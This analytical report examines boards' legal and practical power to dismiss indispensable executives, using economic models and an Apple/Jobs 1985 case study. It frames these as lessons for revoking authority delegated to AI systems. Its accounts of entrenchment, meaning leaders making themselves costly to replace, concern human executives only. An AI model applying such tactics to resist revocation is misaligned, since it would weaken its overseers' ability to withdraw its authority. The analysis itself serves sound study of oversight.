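# Boards' power to dismiss indispensable executives, and what it teaches about revoking an AI's authority

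## What a board may do, and the question this raises

A company's board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority vote. Apple's board stripped Steve Jobs, the company's co-founder, of his operating role in 1985, and the decision stood. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. Both boards had the legal right to act, so the law alone cannot explain why only Apple's decision lasted.

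This raises the question of when a board can in practice dismiss a leader on whom staff, investors or customers depend. A similar question arises with AI systems. People and organisations now hand decisions to these systems while keeping the right to take them back, but they may come to rely on a system so heavily that using that right seems too disruptive.

### Directors, officers and the vote to dismiss

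A board is a small group of people whom shareholders elect, normally at an annual meeting, to direct the company. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large American companies, the board either manages the business itself or directs those who do. Public companies' boards nearly always leave management to the officers, meaning the chief executive, the finance chief and other executives. Directors decide as a body by voting, while officers act individually, using the powers that the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or the board's resolutions give them. One person can be both a director and an officer, as chief executives usually are.

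The Delaware statute has little on firing a chief executive. Section 142(b) leaves the choice of officers and the length of their terms to the bylaws or the board, and an officer serves until a successor takes over or until "earlier resignation or removal". Judges have settled that the board, not the shareholders, removes officers. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) describes a case in which shareholders had adopted a bylaw that let them remove officers over the board's objection. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, struck the bylaw down as an undue interference with the directors' management of the company. Shareholders at another company tried to remove a chief executive by signing a written consent, but failed because the power to hire and fire officers rests solely with the board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on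 Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018).

Other American states mostly follow the *Model Business Corporation Act* (2016), a template drafted by a committee of the American Bar Association. Thirty-six jurisdictions have adopted it in whole or in part, according to Business Law Today's *The Model Business Corporation Act at 75*. Section 8.43(b) explicitly lets the board remove an officer at any time, with or without cause, a power the drafters' official comment calls "unlimited". Some states vary the template. Under Michigan's *Business Corporation Act* (1972), only shareholders can remove an officer they elected, although the board may suspend that officer's authority for cause.

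Dismissing a chief executive can take few votes. In Delaware, unless the company's own rules demand more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the board. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a valid meeting, and three of those five can carry the motion. The directors have to meet because acting without a meeting requires every director's written consent, and a chief executive with a board seat could refuse to sign. Under the Model Act's default rules, a meeting needs only two days' notice, and the notice need not state the meeting's purpose. A chief executive can therefore lawfully lose the post within a few days, without being told beforehand what the meeting is about.

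An employment contract affects how much a dismissal costs the company, but little else. Under section 8.44 of the Model Business Corporation Act, appointing someone as an officer creates no contract rights, and removing that person leaves any existing contract rights intact. A dismissed chief executive whose contract had three years to run may therefore sue for damages. According to the drafters' comment, the executive normally cannot get "specific performance", a court order that the company carry out the contract and so restore the executive to the job.

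British law gives shareholders a similar power over directors, who in Britain often hold executive jobs as well. Under section 168 of the UK *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders may remove a director by ordinary resolution, a simple majority vote, regardless of any agreement between the company and the director. The director keeps any claim to compensation, including compensation for any other appointment that ends with the directorship. The section also slows removal by requiring special notice, which LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?* puts at 28 days, and a vote at an actual meeting. According to the official explanatory note on *Section 168* (2006), Parliament required the meeting to protect the director's right to a hearing. Under section 169, the director may speak there and may have a written defence sent to shareholders beforehand. Delaware's section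 142 and the Model Act's section 8.43 provide no such hearing for an officer.

### Who can remove the directors

Dismissing a chief executive does not remove them from the board. In Delaware only shareholders can remove a director, a rule that the Court of Chancery restated in 2010 and that Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* summarises. So the dismissed executive may well attend and vote at the next board meeting.

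Under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause, subject to two exceptions. Where directors serve staggered terms, so that only some face election each year, shareholders need a cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Where shareholders may give all their votes to one candidate (cumulative voting), a minority large enough to elect a director can also block that director's removal. A company cannot add further protections in its charter. *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017) describes how a Delaware judge held invalid a clause in VAALCO Energy's charter that tried to do so. The Model Act, by contrast, lets a company's articles allow removal of directors only for cause.

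British shareholders cannot contract out of section 168, but the company's articles may protect a director who also holds shares. Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office* warns that this protection can defeat the section in practice.

All of this assumes that the corporation has shareholders. Delaware's section 141(j) allows a corporation without stock, the usual form for a nonprofit, to set different governance rules in its charter. OpenAI's board in 2023 governed a nonprofit and had no shareholders who could vote it out.

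### Founders who outvote the board

Authority normally runs from shareholders to directors to officers. A founder who is also an officer can gain power over the directors by holding shares with extra votes. Fortune (2026) notes that these super-voting shares typically carry 10 or even 20 votes each, compared with one for an ordinary share, and are common at American technology firms, including Meta and Alphabet. Companies say the shares let founders think about the long term, while critics object that they make founders less accountable.

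Suppose a founder owns all of a company's ten-vote shares and the public owns all the one-vote shares. The founder then holds a majority of the votes with anything over one-eleventh of the total shares, about 9.1 percent. If the founder's shares carry twenty votes each, the threshold falls to about 4.8 percent. The board could validly dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder could then use section 141(k) to remove the directors, elect others, and have the new board give back the job. Directors who foresee this have little reason to dismiss the founder.

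SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, went further when it prepared to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Under the charter in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), its filing with the American securities regulator, only holders of ten-vote Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds most of those shares, so his removal would need his own vote. The same class elects a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That spring, Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) put his total voting power at 85 percent, while the *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO* from three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, projected about 79 percent of the votes on about 42 percent of the equity.

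The boards of Meta and Alphabet could at least dismiss their founders briefly, but SpaceX's board cannot. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, the law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the clause "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive. Musk's protection depends on the shares he owns, regardless of how well he runs the company. If he sold enough Class B shares to lose his majority of that class, somebody else could acquire control, and the filing discloses this as a risk to investors.

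A founder can get some of the same protection by contract. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement that required advance approval from its founder and chief executive, Kenneth Moelis, for more than 18 categories of decision. These included appointing or removing officers (JD Supra, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*). A pension fund sued, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery held several of the provisions invalid. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that judgment in January 2026 because the challenge had come too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*).

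Investors buy shares on such terms partly because they think the founder is worth it. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) observe that many investors rate Musk's talents so highly that they see his freedom from constraint as a benefit. Governance scholars at Harvard Law School, quoted by Axios, gave a reason for even his admirers to worry. Leaders who are exceptional at one time often cease to be so, and the best person to run SpaceX at 54 may not be the best at 84. Investors who value a leader today can therefore accept terms that protect the leader after that value is gone.

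### When the right exists and fails

These founder cases are not very puzzling. Either the board has no right to dismiss the founder, or the founder holds a stronger legal right, and anyone who reads the charter can predict the outcome. The harder cases are those in which the board has the right to dismiss, uses it properly, faces no shareholder who can overrule it, and still has to back down. Removing a chief executive takes away a title and the powers that go with it, but it does not oblige engineers to stay, investors to put in more money or customers to renew their orders. All of them can refuse without breaking company law.

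Economists distinguish *formal authority*, the legal right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Here, formal authority is the board's right to remove an executive or withdraw powers. A board that votes to dismiss an executive and reappoints the same person a week later has formal authority throughout, but lacks real authority for at least that week.

The usual explanation for the gap is that the leader is indispensable. *Indispensability* here means how much an organisation would lose if the best available successor replaced its leader, so a brilliant chief executive with an equally brilliant deputy is not very indispensable. *Perceived indispensability* is how much the board, staff or investors believe the organisation would lose, and it can be well above or below the real loss. An engineer deciding whether to sign a letter of protest can rely only on that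 belief.

*Entrenchment* is protection from dismissal for reasons other than being better than the alternatives. Musk's Class B shares would entrench him at SpaceX whether he ran it well or badly. A leader can be entrenched, indispensable or both, and these can look the same from outside because the leader keeps the job in each case. Shareholders should want to keep only a leader who is indispensable.

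An *outside option* is what somebody could get by leaving, such as a post at a rival. The staff's outside options matter as well as the leader's, because a threat to resign carries more weight when another employer is waiting. A *credible dismissal* is a threat of removal that others believe the board would carry out and sustain. OpenAI's board carried out a removal but failed to sustain it.

### What the evidence can show

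No single body of research measures when a board's right to dismiss an executive holds up in practice, so the answer has to come from several kinds of evidence with different faults. Researchers use formal models to work out, from stated assumptions, how dependence on a leader changes what a board will do. These models can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it operates. Case reports record who threatened to leave, how quickly, and whether the board had a replacement at hand. But journalists write about the dramatic confrontations, while a board that weighed its chances and never called the vote leaves almost no trace, so famous reversals are a poor guide to how often boards lose.

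Sudden deaths and illnesses of executives are closer to an experiment than dismissals are. Boards tend to dismiss leaders after bad results, so a company's later performance reflects both the departure and the trouble that led to it. A fatal accident is unrelated to recent profits. Researchers can therefore use the *abnormal return*, the change in the share price beyond what market movements predict, to estimate what investors thought the leader was worth. This bears directly on indispensability but reveals much less about revolt, since supporters cannot campaign to reinstate a chief executive who has died.

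Records of dismissals across many companies show how often boards dismiss chief executives, and after what kind of performance. These figures depend on how researchers identify *forced turnover*, in which a chief executive leaves because the board wants them to, since the company may have announced a resignation "to pursue other interests". Surveys and board records cover *succession readiness*, meaning whether a company has a named replacement who is willing and able to take over at once. Directors who answer these surveys are partly assessing their own work.

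Some outcomes cannot be counted simply as dismissals that held or failed. In a *negotiated exit*, the leader leaves on terms agreed with the board or investors. In a *partial curtailment*, the leader stays but loses some powers or posts. Apple's board began with a partial curtailment of Jobs's role in 1985, while OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman outright, so the two cases that introduce the puzzle are not fully comparable.

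An *AI delegate* is an AI system with authority to act or decide on others' behalf, and *revocation* means withdrawing authority delegated to a person or an AI. The nearest evidence for AI comes from cases where companies withdrew systems that people had come to rely on. These cases can show how users react to losing a system and whether its provider gives way. They are a weaker guide to delegates with wide powers, because a person can depend on a chatbot for advice or company without giving it any authority.

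## Theory: how dependence weakens a right to dismiss

Economists and sociologists have described several ways a right to decide can lose its force. In the simplest, the holder does not know enough to decide well. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, and one of the pairs they had in mind was a board of directors and its management.

### Approving what one cannot judge

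In their model, a principal (here, the board) and an agent (the chief executive) choose among several projects. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be disastrous. Each party spends effort to learn the projects' payoffs. The board succeeds with probability E and the chief executive with probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best, whatever the chief executive recommends. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed chief executive proposes, because picking a project itself would risk disaster. The chief executive's choice therefore prevails with probability (1−E)e, although the board could overrule it at any time.

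Suppose the board is informed one time in five and the chief executive nine times in ten. The chief executive's choice then prevails 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the time. This does little damage if the two want the same things. But if their preferred projects would differ one time in four, then in 18 percent of all cases (a quarter of the 72 percent) the board approves a project it would have rejected had it known more.

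The more capable the chief executive is, the less the board gains by studying harder. In the model, the marginal benefit of the board's attention is (1−αe)B, where B is the profit from the board's favourite project and α is the share of that profit it can expect from the chief executive's favourite. With α at 0.75, raising e from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the benefit from 0.625B to 0.325B. So a board with a capable and fairly trustworthy chief executive has good reason to stop looking closely. Close supervision also discourages the chief executive, who puts less work into finding projects when he expects the board to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole add that real authority shifts towards the agent when the principal is overloaded or a decision is urgent.

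This explains how a board could fail to notice that it should dismiss someone, but not why it would take him back, because nobody in the basic model ever does badly enough to want to quit. A variant called "contingent delegation" comes closer. In it, the agent acts without asking, and the principal can stop him afterwards only by accepting a large loss, as when a legislature impeaches a president. The principal therefore intervenes only if letting the agent carry on would do more harm than stopping him. If stopping a chief executive would do 20 units of harm, the board will tolerate any harm below 20, and a chief executive who knows this can do as he likes within that limit.

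### Taking the job but not the skills

A right to dismiss is harder to use when the board would lose more by using it. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person. He defined A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence grows the more B wants what A can provide, and shrinks the more easily B could get it elsewhere. Emerson left the exact formula to be settled by experiment. He also defined power as the resistance a person could overcome, so it exists even when nobody uses it. A chief executive may therefore have power over a board that has never tried to oppose him.

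Dependence runs both ways, since a chief executive needs the board for the title, the budget and the pay. When one side depends more than the other, Emerson identified four changes that could restore the balance. For a board that depends too heavily on its chief executive, they come to this:

- The board can care less about what only he can deliver, for example by giving up a strategy built around him.
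- It can find other people who could deliver it.
- It can make him value what the board has to give, such as status and money.
- It can join with others so that he has nowhere else to turn.

The third of these, giving status, is the usual way to treat a group's most valued members. Emerson reasoned that they are usually welcome in other groups too, so they depend on their own group least and leave first unless it gives them enough status. A board that gives its chief executive many honours may therefore be trying to keep some power over him.

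Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying loans. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, working paper 1991, published 1994) considers an entrepreneur who borrows to pay for a project that needs his skills. If he breaks the contract, the investor can seize the project's equipment but not his skills, and no court will jail the entrepreneur for refusing to work.

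Suppose a project earns 10 a year, but only if the entrepreneur works on it. He promises to pay the investor 8 a year for two years, keeping 2 for himself. At the start of the second year he threatens to quit. If he does, the investor will own equipment that earns nothing and he will have no job, so neither gets any money until they agree. In Hart and Moore's bargaining game they split the 10 evenly, so his share rises from 2 to 5 and the investor's falls from 8 to 5. Investors who foresee this lend less, and some profitable projects never get funded.

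If the investor could bring in another manager and earn 7 after paying that manager's wages, the entrepreneur would have to offer at least 7 to stay. A board is in much the same position as the investor. When it dismisses a chief executive, it takes back the office and the company's property, but their value depends on who can use them next.

### Becoming costly to replace

So far this section has treated the leader's value as fixed, but a leader can also deliberately increase it. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) described managers who spend shareholders' money on things that they can run better than anyone else. Their smallest example is a secretary whose filing system nobody else can follow. A larger one is a railroad chief executive with spare cash. Paying it out as dividends might be best for shareholders, but if the executive spends it on upgrading the railroad,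 the company has more assets that need a railroad expert to run them.

The mechanism depends on the gap between what the company earns under the incumbent and what it would earn under the next best manager. Suppose an average manager would earn 100 from a line of business and the incumbent earns 120, a gap of 20. He then spends 65 of the company's money on expanding it, so that an average manager would earn 150 and he earns 180. The company's earnings under him have risen by 60, so shareholders are 5 worse off, but the gap has grown to 30. If he can bargain for half the gap in pay and perks, he gains 5, and he is also harder to replace. This works only if the company cannot easily undo the investment. A new manager can dismiss surplus staff but can sell a specialised plant only at a loss.

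Shleifer and Vishny call the result entrenchment. In this report's terms, though, the manager has become more indispensable, because the company would lose more without him. Their model represents entrenchment in the narrower sense separately, with a number C that measures the board's leniency. The board fires the manager only if a replacement would earn the company more than C in extra profit. C is near zero for an alert board but can be high for a passive one, which may tolerate a large shortfall for years.

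A manager can tie a company's employees, as well as its physical assets, to himself. He can promise valued employees promotions and good pay without putting anything in writing, so the promises hold only if he keeps his word and his job. If the employees expect less from a successor, some of them will leave when he does. Shleifer and Vishny cite the film-maker Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. They also use this kind of loyalty to explain why a company's shares sometimes jump when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though firing him would have been a mistake. They argue that when an executive dies, his customers and staff mostly stay with the company, which no longer has to pay him, but an executive who is dismissed can take them with him.

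The leader may also influence who sits on the board. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, modelled the choice of new directors as open or tacit bargaining between the existing directors and the chief executive. His bargaining power depends on how able the directors think he is compared with possible successors. They revise that opinion as results come in, so a run of good years lets him obtain a less independent board, which then watches him less closely. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, his past performance has raised C. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, fitted a similar model to data and found that most of what the two sides bargain over ends up in the chief executive's pay.

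A chief executive's protection from dismissal depends on perceived indispensability. One who seems better than the alternatives is rewarded with friendly directors, whether the reason is talent or luck. Those directors will still be on the board if the luck runs out, which leaves the chief executive entrenched.

### When dismissal pays

These ideas can go into a single comparison. Let V be the company's value under the present leader, leaving aside the harm that worries the board, and let h be the harm the board expects if he stays. Let S be its value under the successor and c the cost of the change. Finally, let p be the chance of a walkout by staff, and L what a walkout would cost. The board gains by dismissing if

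S − c − pL > V − h.

Suppose V = 100, h = 15, S = 95, c = 5 and L = 60. Keeping the leader is worth 85, and dismissing him is worth 90 if everyone stays. If the probability of a walkout is p, dismissal is worth 90 − 60p, which exceeds 85 only when p is below 1/12, or about 8 percent. At a 10 percent chance of a walkout, the board should keep him, even though it rightly believes that the company would be better off under someone else with its staff intact.

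Small changes in the other terms move that limit a long way.

| Change from the example | Dismissal pays if the chance of a walkout is below |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| A successor is ready, so c falls from 5 to 2 | 13.3% |
| The board must search for one, so c rises from 5 to 10 | Never pays |
| A rival would hire the staff, so L rises from 60 to 100 | 5% |
| The board finds serious misconduct, so h rises from 15 to 40 | 50% |
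| The board can curtail his powers instead, so V falls to 97 and h to 6 | Never pays |

A ready successor lowers the cost of the change. If staff know and trust that person, S also rises and p falls, so naming a successor in advance may be worth more than the table shows. A rival's job offer makes a walkout both more likely and more costly, because the staff who leave strengthen a competitor.

Partial curtailment raises the value of keeping the executive. By taking away the powers that worry it and leaving him the rest, the board gives up 3 of his value and avoids 9 of the harm. Keeping him is now worth 91, which is more than dismissing him would be worth even if nobody walked out. These figures are based on him accepting the smaller job. If he resigns in anger, the board faces the same walkout risk it was trying to avoid, perhaps without a successor ready.

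All six terms are guesses on the day of the vote, and p is the hardest to guess. Suppose the directors put p at 5 percent, which makes dismissal worth 87 to them, and they vote for it. Within days most of the staff threaten to leave, and the directors revise p to 90 percent. The dismissal is now worth 90 − 54 = 36, while taking the leader back would restore something near 85, minus the embarrassment. Both the dismissal and the reversal can be sensible, given what the directors knew each time. But staff who expect the board to reason like this have a strong incentive to make the threat, so a board known to give way will have its dismissals challenged more often.

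The comparison also assumes that directors care only about the company's value. Some will also weigh the unpleasantness of the fight or the risk to their own seats, which in effect raises c. Researchers have estimated the cost implied by boards' behavior, and their figures appear later with the records of dismissals.

### Why staff leave together or stay together

In a walkout, each employee's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do, a situation game theorists call a coordination game. This means p can't be reliably estimated from ordinary staff turnover. If each employee decided independently, with an 8 percent chance of leaving, a company of a thousand people would lose about eighty of them and almost never half.

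Suppose an employee values her job at 10 if everyone else stays, but at only 2 if everyone else leaves and little of the company remains. Leaving alone is worth 4 to her, and leaving with all her colleagues to join the old leader elsewhere is worth 7. If she expects the others to stay, she stays, since 10 is more than 4. If she expects them to leave, she leaves, since 7 is more than 2. Her colleagues have the same preferences. So, with no change in their finances or their opinion of the leader, they could all stay or all leave, and both outcomes are stable.

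An employee's choice depends on how many of her colleagues she expects to leave. If her payoffs change in proportion to the share who leave, she is better off going once she expects more than about 55 percent of them to go. If a rival promises every employee a job, and this makes leaving worth 3 more to her whatever the others do, that threshold falls to about 27 percent. Leaving alone is then worth 7, which is still less than the 10 she gets from staying at a healthy company. The offer can still draw employees away if it makes them think that enough of their colleagues might accept.

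This makes public gestures more powerful than private grumbling. A hundred employees may each be willing to leave if the others do, yet all stay because none of them knows the others are willing. They can all find out at once from a letter with a growing list of names. Signing is also much easier than resigning, especially if the signers expect the board to back down before they have to act, so the number of signatures probably overstates how many would leave. But the directors can't find out the true number without letting the deadline pass. The OpenAI and Market Basket cases show how such threats went in practice.

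The board can also influence employees' expectations. A respected successor who starts work the same day, or a few senior engineers who say publicly that they are staying, can persuade the rest of the staff that the company will survive. Delay helps whichever side is better at talking to the staff. If the directors say nothing for two days while the leader's friends call everyone, employees will base their expectations on those calls.

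Emerson saw such coalitions as a general way for weaker parties to gain power, and his large-scale example was organised labour. Each employee depends on the company more than it depends on her, but employees acting together control something the company cannot replace. In cases involving boards, employees may form a coalition on behalf of a leader much more powerful than any of them.

### Being needed is not yet power

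The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (English edition, 1968) that power does not simply follow from being needed. He was discussing the claim that state officials must be gaining power because modern societies could no longer do without them. Some socialists said the same of industrial workers. Weber answered that slaves had been just as indispensable in economies where they did the work and free men thought labour degrading, yet the slaves did not hold power.

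The objection is serious because owners in a slave economy would have lost almost everything without slaves, and they knew it. Both real and perceived indispensability were as high as they could be, yet the slaves had no say over the owners. The point also applies to people who aren't held by force. Weber observed that monarchs could easily replace awkward officials because other candidates were always waiting for promotion, and that, as a rule, only officials with property of their own could afford to risk their posts. He added that an invading army could keep a conquered country's administration running by changing the people at the top. The officials as a body were indispensable, but most of them obeyed whoever was in charge.

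One reply is that Weber was writing about classes, while a board deals with a particular person. An economy can need slaves without needing any one of them, since an owner could buy another when one died. This answers only part of the objection, because even a gifted slave who was hard to replace still belonged to his owner. Being needed therefore gives a person power only when some other condition is also met.

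The slave could not lawfully withhold his work. His owner could answer a refusal with violence, whereas Hart and Moore's investor can only take the equipment. Bolton, Wang and Yang (2014), in *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management*, trace the whole Hart and Moore theory to the fact that nobody can legally agree to enslave himself to a firm in return for finance. Executives and engineers are free to withhold their work wherever boards of this kind exist, but how much they can withhold varies. An executive who has written down what he knows and trained a deputy can withhold less than one who carries the customer relationships in his head.

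People who are indispensable only as a group must also be able to act together. Slave owners had good reason to keep slaves from organising, and could punish a single slave who refused to work without much loss to the estate. Staff at a modern company have shared chat channels and each other's telephone numbers, so they can arrange a joint threat far more easily. A chief executive can threaten to leave without coordinating with anyone, but much of the damage he can do depends on how many others would follow him.

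An outside option is not strictly necessary for bargaining power. Hart and Moore's entrepreneur can earn nothing elsewhere, yet he raises his share from 2 to 5 because the investor would also get nothing if they failed to agree. But an outside option lets people hold out and makes others believe that they will, which is why Weber's officials with private fortunes could defy a king and engineers with a rival's offer can defy a board.

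Where these conditions are missing, even a dominant leader may have little hold on an organisation. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, had spent years removing every independent statesman from his ministry, until the remaining ministers depended on him completely. But their posts came from the state, so they kept them when he resigned. Weber wrote that Bismarck was surprised to see them carry on with their work unconcerned, as if one part of a machine had been exchanged for another.

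## Case report: Apple and Steve Jobs, 1985

In early 1985 Steve Jobs was Apple's chairman, its largest shareholder with 11.3 percent of the stock, and general manager of the division that made the Macintosh, the computer on which Apple had staked its future. John Sculley, whom Jobs had recruited from Pepsi-Cola in 1983, was president and chief executive. Jobs was never chief executive in the 1980s. He was Sculley's superior as chairman and his subordinate as a division manager. *The Restructuring of Apple Computer* (Pollack, 1985) suggests that this awkward overlap may explain some of the friction between them.

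### Weak sales and the April vote

That August, Uttal's *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* reconstructed the dispute from the accounts of anonymous insiders. The Macintosh division had planned to sell 150,000 machines over the 1984 Christmas season but fell about 50,000 short. Sales then dropped to 19,000 a month in the first quarter of 1985 and kept falling. Apple's quarterly profit fell from $46 million to $10 million. Jobs's engineers were months late with a large disk drive that Apple needed to sell the Macintosh to businesses. The older Apple II, made by a separate division, earned most of the profits. Jobs once told that division's marketing staff that they worked for the "dull and boring product division".

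Sculley described the argument over strategy in a 2011 interview, Greelish's *John Sculley*. Jobs wanted to cut the Macintosh's price, keep advertising it heavily and give the Apple II less attention. Sculley thought Apple could not afford this and took the matter to the board. The directors asked Mike Markkula, a former Apple president who owned 9 percent of the stock, to find out which of the two was right. Markkula interviewed executives for about ten days and sided with Sculley. Uttal did not report this inquiry, so the account of it depends on Sculley's memory about 25 years later.

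The board met on 10 and 11 April. In Uttal's account, the directors had been pressing Sculley since December to assert himself, and they now urged him to make it clear that he was the chief executive. He answered that this was hard when one of his division heads was also chairman of the board. The directors decided that Jobs would give up the Macintosh division, but set no date.

Later accounts are more dramatic. CNNMoney's *John Sculley's palace coup* describes a meeting of nearly 24 hours in which Sculley and Jobs each tried to oust the other. According to Mac History's *Showdown at Apple*, Sculley told the directors to back him or find a new chief executive. If he did, keeping Jobs in charge of the Macintosh was also risky, because the board could have lost Sculley, who was running the company.

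### From the May revolt to the September resignation

The resolution set no date, so Sculley took it to mean a gradual handover, while Jobs took it as a reprieve. Sculley lined up Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple France, as the next manager of the Macintosh division. Jobs had agreed to this, but was outraged when Gassée asked for a written date for his promotion. Jobs began telling friends that the board would have to choose between him and Sculley, and he sounded out directors and senior managers. One director told him that the board supported Sculley and that he should stop being childish.

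On Thursday 23 May, Jobs's aides urged him to fight and proposed telephoning the directors one by one. Sculley heard of the plan almost immediately. Cult of Mac's *Steve Jobs attempts a boardroom coup* adds that Jobs meant to act while Sculley was in China, and that he tried to recruit Gassée, who told Sculley.

Sculley confronted Jobs in front of the executive committee the next morning. The committee spent three hours looking for a role for Jobs and found none. That afternoon Jobs, in tears, told his aides that he was resigning. They talked him out of it, but his engineering director, Robert Belleville, quit on the spot. Over the holiday weekend Jobs asked Sculley for an operating job and invited Markkula to dinner to win him over, but Markkula said little. On 28 May Sculley told Jobs by telephone that he would have no operating role.

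The reorganisation Apple announced on 31 May merged the two product divisions and divided their work by function. Delbert Yocam, who had run the Apple II division, took over engineering, manufacturing and distribution, and Gassée ran product development under him. William Campbell took American sales and marketing. Jobs stayed on as chairman. Two weeks later the company said it would close three of its six factories and cut 1,200 jobs. In July Sculley told reporters that there was no role for Jobs in running Apple "either today or in the future", according to a San Jose Mercury News report collected in Technologizer's *Steve Jobs Steps Down the First Time* (2011).

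Jobs spent the summer mostly out of sight. On 12 September he told the board that he was starting a company to make computers for universities. *Steve Jobs vs. Apple* (Wise, 1985) reports that the directors liked the idea enough to consider buying 10 percent of the company. At seven the next morning Jobs telephoned Sculley with the names of five Apple employees who would join him. They included key designers, and Apple's interest turned to anger.

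Jobs's resignation letter, *I am but 30 and want still to contribute and achieve* (1985), is dated 17 September. Eckhouse (1985) reports in *It's Final* that Apple sent it back because Jobs had resigned as chairman but not as a director, and that the company accepted a second version on 19 September.

### Fired or resigned

In his resignation letter, Jobs asked Apple to make clear that the decision to leave was his. He wrote that he had offered on 12 September to step down and that the board had asked him to wait a week. He also complained that the reorganisation had left him with "no work to do" and no access even to routine management reports. Ten years later he was angrier. In a television documentary quoted by Mac History, he said that he had hired "the wrong guy" and that Sculley had destroyed ten years of his work, "starting with me".

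Arthur Rock, a venture capitalist and one of Apple's most forceful directors, also denied that the board fired Jobs. "Everybody thinks we fired him, but we didn't," he said in Stanford Law School's *Arthur Rock on the Early Venture Capital Decisions*; the board had told Jobs that he could not run the company anymore. When his interviewer suggested that they had demoted Jobs in a way he would find incompatible with staying, Rock replied, "Absolutely." Sculley likewise told Greelish that Jobs lost the Macintosh division, went on sabbatical and eventually resigned.

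These accounts differ more in tone than in fact. The board took away Jobs's work in May, and he gave up his title in September. Researchers counting forced turnover among chief executives would leave Jobs out, because he was not one. Those who also count other executives would have to decide whether he was removed in May or resigned in September.

### The departures and the lawsuit

The five employees who left with Jobs for his new company, NeXT, were hard to replace. Richard Page had designed prototypes of a more powerful Macintosh, Dan'l Lewin had set up the programme that sold Macintoshes to colleges, and Susan Barnes had been the Macintosh division's controller. Other designers had already left. *Now, Sculley Goes It Alone At Apple* (Pollack, 1985) reported that by late September the core of the team that created the Macintosh was gone and Apple had no senior engineer to guide its products.

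Apple sued Jobs and Page on 23 September in a California court. It accused Jobs of taking company secrets and of recruiting staff for a rival while he was still chairman. It also objected that he had sold a large block of Apple stock without disclosing his plans, and asked for at least $5 million. Jobs called the suit absurd. He said he had already offered to avoid seven technologies on a list Apple gave him, to solicit no Apple employees for a year and to hire none for six months (Pollack, 1985, *Jobs Calls Apple Suit 'a Shock'*).

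The two sides settled on 17 January 1986. *Steven Jobs Settles Suit Filed by Apple* (Pollack, 1986) sets out the terms, which included the same two limits on hiring. NeXT also agreed not to sell any computer before July 1987, to make its machines more powerful than Apple's, and to let Apple inspect prototypes for trade secrets, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. Jobs said he had not planned to sell anything before the autumn of 1987 anyway. Apple had only 30 days for each inspection, which trade-secrets experts regarded as a coup for Jobs, according to *Apple Computer and Jobs Reach Pact Barring Sale of New Machine* (Gray, 1986).

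So Apple, like the investor in Hart and Moore's model, protected some of its property but did not get any engineers back. By January six more employees had joined Jobs, bringing the total to eleven, fewer than one for every 400 of the roughly 4,800 people who remained at Apple after the layoffs.

### Why the decision held

Apple did not need to find a new chief executive, because Sculley already held the job. Within three days of his call to Jobs, he had divided the Macintosh division's work among managers who knew the company. In the comparison set out earlier, the cost of the change, c, was low. Apple also had about $190 million in cash and no long-term debt, so no outside investor could make Jobs's return a condition of more money. Its profits came mainly from the Apple II, which Jobs neither ran nor much liked. Apple stood to lose future products by losing Jobs, but that loss would take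 years to appear.

The evidence on where Apple's senior managers stood is mixed. Uttal wrote that Yocam and Campbell felt unable to speak up for either Jobs or Sculley at the meeting on 24 May. A week after the meeting, Pollack reported that Jobs's removal partly reflected the urging of Apple's newer managers. Yocam and Campbell both took larger jobs in the reorganisation, and by September they were defending the company against Jobs in the press. The board needed them to keep working, and they did, as Bismarck's ministers had after he resigned.

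Lower in the company, Jobs had too few supporters for a general revolt. His own division was devoted to him, but much of the Apple II division resented him. Larry Tesler, who worked at Apple then, recalled that everyone had felt terrorised by Jobs at some point and that people were both relieved and worried when he went. Uttal heard threats and rumours of resignations, but reported no organised demand to bring him back. Even Jobs's strongest supporters thought the new structure was an improvement. The slump in the computer industry probably discouraged people from leaving, and in May Jobs had no new company for them to join.

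Jobs lobbied several directors but could not split the board either. His shares and Markkula's together came to about 20 percent, so he would have needed the support of many other shareholders to replace the board. Rock admitted that he did not understand how a computer was made, which put him in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal. But the directors may have known more than outsiders usually do. If Sculley remembered Markkula's inquiry correctly, the board had its own evidence about the Macintosh and did not have to rely on Jobs's or Sculley's word.

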